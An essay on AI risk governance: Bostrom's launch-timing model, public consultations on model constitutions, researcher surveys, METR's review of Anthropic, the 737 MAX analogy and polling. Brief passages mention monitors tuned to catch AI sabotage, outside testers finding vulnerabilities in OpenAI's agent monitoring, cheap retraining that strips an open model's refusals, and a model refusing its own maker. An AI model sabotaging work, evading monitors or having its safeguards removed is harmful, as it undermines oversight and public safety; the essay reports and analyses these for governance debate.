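Bostrom's paper shows how much depends on whose interests count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

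(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The benefits matter a great deal here. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Few people would accept such odds, and Bostrom allows for some of the reasons. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He also lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. In the version of the model that does this, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

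(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The table applies this to three people who all face a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
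| 8 | At once | 50% |
| 40 | After about 9 years | 19% |
| 60 | After about 13 years | 13% |

A man of 80 and his granddaughter could agree on every fact, each want only to live as long as possible, and still disagree by more than a decade about when to launch. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. So it matters who sits on the panel. He notes that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they and their successors may each find good reasons to put off the launch.

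These results count only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Counting future people doesn't always favour waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found it surprisingly easy for a risk of a few percent to be rational for humanity to take, since people face other dangers while they wait. The second panel would also have voted to launch if it had expected those dangers to add much to the chance of extinction over the ten years. Binder adds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is a reason to care who decides.

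Bostrom doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves. If pressed for a practical lesson, he would suggest moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the real system. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this sort of argument for speed "abhorrent". Haggstrom is 58 and, on Bostrom's model, has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people. Bostrom acknowledges that people's views don't have to follow their narrow self-interest.

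### Values inside the technical work

Smaller choices of value come up throughout training and testing, and often nobody outside the company sees them. Suppose engineers can set a monitor in two ways. One setting catches 99 of every 100 acts of sabotage but halts one harmless job in 20. The other catches 90 and halts one harmless job in 200. Engineers can measure all four rates, but picking a setting means deciding how much useful work to give up for more safety.

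The choice of what to test raises the same problem. A panel of parents or trade unionists might have started with harm to children or the loss of jobs rather than the dangers on Hassabis's list. His list is easy to defend if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but choosing that aim is a judgement about which harms matter most.

Default behaviour can't be neutral either. When Huang and colleagues asked their two models whether the moon landing was faked, the one trained on the public's principles explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the one trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. A developer has to decide which reply is better before training can reward it.

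Obedience is the hardest case because it affects what "aligned" means. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's January constitution in which the company tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. On the value-free definition, a model that refuses its maker's order has failed, unless its maker wanted it to refuse. An engineer can't tell whether such a refusal is a success or a fault without knowing whose orders ought to count and what makes power illegitimate.

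Technical work and the choice of values overlap, although many tasks are clearly one or the other. Deciding how to speed up a training run, for example, doesn't require a public vote. The overlap is worst when a safety decision requires weighing one group's losses against another's gains.

### What happened when developers asked the public

Anthropic's 2023 exercise had the most direct effect on a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials with them had gone badly. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

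The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. A model that can send emails could do it today, so the technical reason for excluding this preference about values no longer holds.

To choose among the rest, the researchers used software that sorted voters into two groups with different opinions. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed, the statement scored 0.6. It would fail, because the cut-off was about 0.72, even though about 86% of all voters supported it. A statement typically needed about 85% support in both groups. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution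 would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups, but not people too few to form their own group. A small religious minority, for example, could vote together against a rule and barely change its score.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine areas tested, and human raters found the two about equally helpful. Both were research models, and Anthropic remained free to decide what to do with the result. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 79-page January constitution doesn't mention the exercise.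 Abiri credits the company for publishing its values, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects.

OpenAI consulted a broader group, but on narrower questions. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 sensitive prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. They did not comment on the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution, as a whole. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

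That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. The model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the written rules were vague. The disagreements were concentrated in political material, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned some of them into changes to the Spec after an internal review that could adopt, postpone or reject each proposal. It didn't immediately adopt proposals on erotica or political messages tailored to particular audiences, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI worried that looser rules might allow manipulation on a mass scale. Participants had no reason to consider that risk because they judged one answer at a time. The objection is fair, but OpenAI never asked the participants what they thought of it, or whether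 the final wording matched what they had meant.

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports Anthropic's 2026 talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic invited them for their learning, not as a sample of the public. It says their views might influence Claude's constitution, but it hasn't promised that they will.

A conversation with scholars of character led to a technical experiment. They had described how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests when the tool was part of how it made decisions. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. If the result holds up, a discussion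 of values will have contributed to the engineering.

In the most recent exercise, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide AI safety budgets among competing priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion, sending an AI agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single AI least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, even people who took part directly were talking to AI agents playing invented characters, so they never had to persuade another person.

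In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues also found that an agent had more influence over the budget if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than agents built on any of four rival models. The apparently technical choice of a model for such a system could therefore change whose priorities won. The study didn't alter any deployed model or real budget.

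The Anthropic and OpenAI surveys both looked mainly for what people agreed on, so the public had the most influence on the least disputed questions, and the companies still had to settle the disputed ones. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. This would at least show people which disputes a developer had decided for them, though a model would still have to act one way or another when a contested provision applied.

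### A People's AI Constitution Council

Kevin Frazier's proposal in Tech Policy Press would take part of the final say away from the companies. Its council of 100 Americans, chosen at random, would work as follows:

1. AI companies, nonprofits and universities submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
2. Experts in government and industry write the council members' training materials, and CAISI probably checks them.
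3. CAISI analyses the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluates how models trained on them perform.
4. The council selects three constitutions, which normally stay in force for two years. If AI changes so much that one becomes inadequate, CAISI can call the council back and suggest amendments.
5. The federal government makes adoption of one of the three a condition for its AI contracts.

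The next council could keep the three constitutions, amend them or replace them. A developer could ignore all three and give up federal business, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that met the federal standard.

Frazier divides the work sensibly. Citizens don't have to write training documents, and CAISI can warn them about a constitution that sounds good but produces a bad model. But the council can choose only from what others submit, which is a weakness. If companies write most of the drafts, the council may only be choosing among versions of what the companies already wanted. Since three constitutions would qualify, each company could also adopt whichever suited it best. The signature route is a partial remedy, though a group able to gather 100,000 names is probably well organised and may have its own agenda.

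Federal purchasing is a strong lever only if the government wants to use it. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the Defense Department demanded unrestricted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Under Frazier's plan, the same government would have to insist on citizens' restrictions that its officials might dislike. Anthropic has also said that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on its public constitution. The council would add little in such cases if the government exempted military contracts.

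### Choosing values before alignment is solved

A constitution is useful only to the extent that a model follows it. Frazier calls today's constitutions very effective, and the two models in the 2023 experiment differed in ways that matched their principles. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

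For present models, this is a reason to measure better while continuing to ask the public. More than a billion people use AI, and its default answers affect them even if it follows its principles imperfectly. The problem is much worse for superintelligence. If MIRI is right that developers can't yet give such a system a goal of their choosing, even the best constitution would make almost no difference to what it did. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of following its constitution, improving the text would do, on average, a tenth as much good as it would for one that was certain to follow it.

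Decisions about risk, by contrast, have to be made before the technical problem is solved. If researchers had solved alignment completely, nobody would need to decide how large a chance of losing control to accept. The two panels have to vote only because a 2% risk remains. The public's claim to a say in that decision is therefore strongest while alignment is unsolved. Leaving questions of value until afterwards, as Hassabis's sequence suggests, would be too late.

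*Alignment is not enough* argues that people can't leave the choice of aims until afterwards either. It imagines a company called Onus that announces an AGI with a certificate guaranteeing that it will do whatever Onus intends. Other companies and governments would immediately want it. Rivals might try to steal it, and the US government might seize it on national security grounds. Onus could ask the AGI to design a fair way to share control, but many people would distrust a plan from Onus's own machine.

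The essay suggests that the major powers could form a council whose members each held part of a secret key, so that the AGI would run only on tasks they all approved. They would probably approve cancer research but not military uses. Negotiating this could take years. Starting late would be less worrying, the essay says, if one company were several years ahead of the others. Bostrom estimates that the leading company today is only a few months ahead.

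## Whether AI professionals agree and are free to act on what they know

A company that leads its rivals by only a few months has little time to let anyone check its judgement, so people who leave the decision to its experts have to trust them in advance. AI professionals have fewer of the advantages that make it reasonable to trust weather forecasters, who mostly agree about tomorrow's weather, find out every day whether they were right, and don't lose money by predicting rain.

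### How far researchers agree about the danger

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before this summer's failures. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

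The researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Their answers varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If the researchers who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to give a chance of 10% or more, the true share would be about 28% rather than 51%.

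In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how they worded the question. The 2024 answers about timing varied even more. The median date by which machines would be as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while the median for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by how people understood the two questions.

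Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for framing its question in a way that inflated the danger. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, perhaps because an earlier write-up described it too briefly.

In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. Most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society.

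Nearly 40% of the 103 people surveyed wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With a sample of this size, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, so the result can't establish that most researchers want to slow or stop it.

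The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has released interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. As SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and many worked on safety teams, so the interviews show that some insiders are alarmed but not how many.

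Averaging one researcher's 1% estimate of the risk with another's 25% gives 13%, which is enormous by normal engineering standards. So an outsider can conclude that the danger is serious even though researchers disagree. Their disagreement is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants the experts to decide when the danger is small enough to go ahead, because the answer would depend on which experts they asked.

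### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks people who fear superintelligence and those who are sceptical of the danger sincerely start from different assumptions. Nielsen finds the common explanation that each side says whatever pays too glib, because some people who fear superintelligence have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and sceptics would rather stay alive than get rich.

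One of these is about what science has yet to discover. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. If there is, a superintelligence that helps people do science could find it centuries early, and a single group could use it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had, by one historian's estimate, enough sarin to kill more than four million people.

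Sceptics reply that institutions deal with dangers as they appear, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen accepts that this usually works, but doubts it would if AI's abilities jumped.

Nielsen's argument also divides people who take the risk seriously. An aligned AI would refuse to design a plague, but somebody could remove the refusal. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from them. An alignment researcher could accept Esvelt's result and still think the work reduces the risk overall, because it makes an AI takeover less likely.

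In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio treats the disagreement as partly about who has the burden of proof. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Bengio thinks that with so much at stake, people who see no danger need very strong evidence, and that most of them offer intuitions instead. Someone who agrees that nobody knows how to do this, but thinks the people who are worried should produce their evidence first, can conclude that development should continue.

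Bengio puts more weight on self-interest than Nielsen does. When a risk is very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. These explanations are compatible, since a developer can sincerely hold an optimistic assumption partly because it is convenient.

### The experts' record

Experts who disagree may still deserve more trust than anyone else if they have usually been closer to the truth. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

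| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of more than 1,000 researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
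| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None by now | None so far |

Todd chose the comparisons and graded some of his own forecasts, though he is frank about his misses. His results show that professionals have a real advantage over outsiders in judging how fast AI will improve. But the professionals also shared an error. The researchers who were wrong by almost three decades about mathematics were answering the same survey that produced the 10% median risk. If AI arrives much sooner than they expected, there will be less time for safety work than they may have assumed when they estimated that risk.

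Skill at predicting AI capabilities may not carry over to predicting safety. Someone predicting a test score can extrapolate from many earlier scores and find out within months whether the prediction was right, but there are no past superintelligences from which to predict whether the next one will be safe.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also very hard to score. Suppose one researcher puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, the second forecast looks only slightly better, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. If one does happen, there may be nobody left to compare them. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel Todd joined, scores experts' predictions over time, but even a perfect record on its other questions would be weak evidence that an expert is right about this one.

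Expertise in a neighbouring subject can even mislead. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. AI developers are better placed than Leahy was because they work on the technology they are judging. But their confidence that technical obstacles will be overcome, which helped company leaders forecast AI capabilities, could make developers too sure that they will solve alignment in time.

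### Who can overrule whom

Knowing about a danger isn't much use to people who can't act on it. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's filing to go public on 26 October 2026, people who buy its shares will have almost no control over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

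Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

This protects Anthropic from one kind of commercial pressure, because shareholders who wanted a risky model released early couldn't outvote the founders. It also means that shareholders who thought the founders were being reckless couldn't stop them. The trust could replace directors, but only if its members were willing to use that power and knew enough to see when they should.

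A developer with this structure still needs money to pay for computing power, and it loses customers if its models fall behind. Staff who own shares also have a personal stake. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a safety delay cut the price by 10%, and would usually lose nothing comparable by keeping quiet. That is a reason to want somebody else to check what the employee says, though it doesn't mean the employee would lie.

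Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The dispute was not simply about safety, but it suggests that a trust or board may be unable to overrule a popular chief executive even when it has the formal power to do so.

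### What METR found at Anthropic

The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to test results for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

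The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. Its staff disagreed about some of the evidence, and most had not expected a substantial acceleration.

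In an August report, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This may have been literally true, because if AI caused 80% of a doubling, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.8 times. But METR also reviewed the August report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

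In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so at the time.

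METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but not what the material was. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

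Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular passage to protect the public or to protect the company.

Still, the arrangement produced an unwelcome finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Five days later, the company said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen. McCandlish had already promised a statement on the subject, so METR may not have prompted the disclosure.

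### The staff letter and the resignations

AI professionals have spoken publicly about the pace of AI development. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

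Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Some of the most powerful people in the industry were therefore asking the US government to help them do something they felt unable to do alone.

They may have been right that they needed help. Several rivals backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the same weeks, METR was finding that Amodei's own company had doubled its pace. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far they depend on each other and could just stop. John Schulman, an OpenAI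 co-founder who has since left, signed the letter but added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Employees with less authority can argue, refuse a task or leave. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI's own builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His resignation prompted others to speak publicly. Paul Christiano, a former government safety official, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

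Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda stays at DeepMind because he believes his work there directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he didn't. Each choice makes sense for the person making it, but together such choices can distort a company's picture of what its researchers think. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think a project is too dangerous, and 15 of them resign. A poll of the remaining staff would show that the share who object had fallen from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

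Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Such suspicion is most warranted when employees offer reassurance. When they warn that their own product may kill everyone, they are mostly speaking against their financial interest, which makes the warning more credible. Some sceptics reply that frightening claims also advertise the product's power, which is a fair point about executives raising money but doesn't explain why someone would resign.

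### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator leaves much of the checking to the company it regulates. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who know the design best. These employees act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

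Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

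The House transportation committee described the commercial pressure on Boeing in its final report that September. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present the new software as unimportant. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. In a company survey the following year, 39% of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

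A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading activated the software. The FAA then estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the model. It returned to service in the United States after 20 months, with software that compares two sensors.

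The government could legally have refused to certify the MAX, but this power didn't save the passengers because officials lacked information that Boeing had. AI regulators are weaker on both points. No American agency certifies frontier models, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would answer to the industry. Boeing's engineers could have explained exactly what MCAS would do with a bad sensor reading, but AI developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do.

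One disaster can't show that delegation usually fails. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and for more than nine years before April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a major US airline. The case also doesn't suggest that ordinary citizens would have spotted the fault, which lay in the details of a control system. Some engineers saw the danger, and the failure was mostly in how that knowledge was handled afterwards.

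The comparison is weakest on repair, because there might be no investigators after a failed critical try with AI. After the crashes, investigators recovered the flight recorders, found the cause and made the manufacturer change the design. The second crash happened because people responded too slowly to the first.

### Independent experts as the remedy

The natural response to an expert's conflict of interest is to find another expert who doesn't have it. A patient who suspects that a surgeon is recommending an operation for the fee asks another surgeon rather than a layperson. On this view, the failures at Boeing and the possible failures at an AI company are reasons to protect specialists better, not to give laypeople control.

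Congress mostly took this view after the MAX. A law it passed in December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which employees do the work, and made it an offence for managers to pressure them. The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, which found in 2024 that some employees still hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation.

Outsiders with good access can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported on three weeks they spent testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. A panel of laypeople would probably have found none in the same three weeks.

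Each outsider given access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A determined government might get further than those attackers did, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators take away with them.

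The reply about independent experts is convincing on testing, but experts can't make themselves independent. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what METR could see and removed what it didn't want published. An evaluator with a legal right to the evidence would not need an invitation, and only a legislature can create that right. In the Boeing case, relatives of the dead campaigned for the 2020 law, and politicians who were not aircraft engineers passed it.

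Lay people can therefore have power over the conditions experts work under without doing the experts' job. Thezvi has suggested that members of Congress ask for METR's full report and subpoena it. Reading it in closed session would let someone outside Anthropic see what the company had removed, while keeping the roadmap from its competitors.

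## Whether lay people can judge the risks of AI well

If members of Congress did obtain METR's full report, they would still have to interpret it, and most of them know little more about training AI than their voters do. Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether they could do so, because a poll records what people think on the spot, perhaps about something they have never considered before. After weeks of hearing witnesses, the same people might change their minds, though they might still be wrong.

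### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, 8% said it was too slow and about a quarter thought it was about right. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

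People who say AI is developing too fast can mean very different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*. Someone with either worry could give a pollster the same answer, but a law that slowed down self-driving trucks would address only the worry about jobs.

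Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the question. When Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give either answer. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked about the level of risk instead, and 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Politico poll described in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought extinction almost certain. Talking Points Memo adds that majority opinion is not a good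 proxy for reality on this question.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys about AI to see how much the wording matters. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Other surveys without a middle answer found more enthusiasm, but in all five, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

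Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for are sometimes badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

People can also ask for things in polls that may conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% favoured the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one. Yet 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most people want AI development to slow down and also want the United States to develop AI faster than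 China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough, but the pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up otherwise.

People's opinions can change when a question mentions a trade-off. In a March 2026 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). People deciding whether to lift a real pause would have to consider dozens of such trade-offs.

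Some people have no settled opinion. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when a survey offers that option.

### The public's preference for independent experts

In *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom also asked 2,036 people whom they trusted to make sure that companies develop AI with proper safeguards. Of the respondents, 56% trusted independent experts, 50% technology companies, 42% federal agencies and 35% elected officials in Washington. Independent experts came first among both Republicans and Democrats, though by only one point among Republicans.

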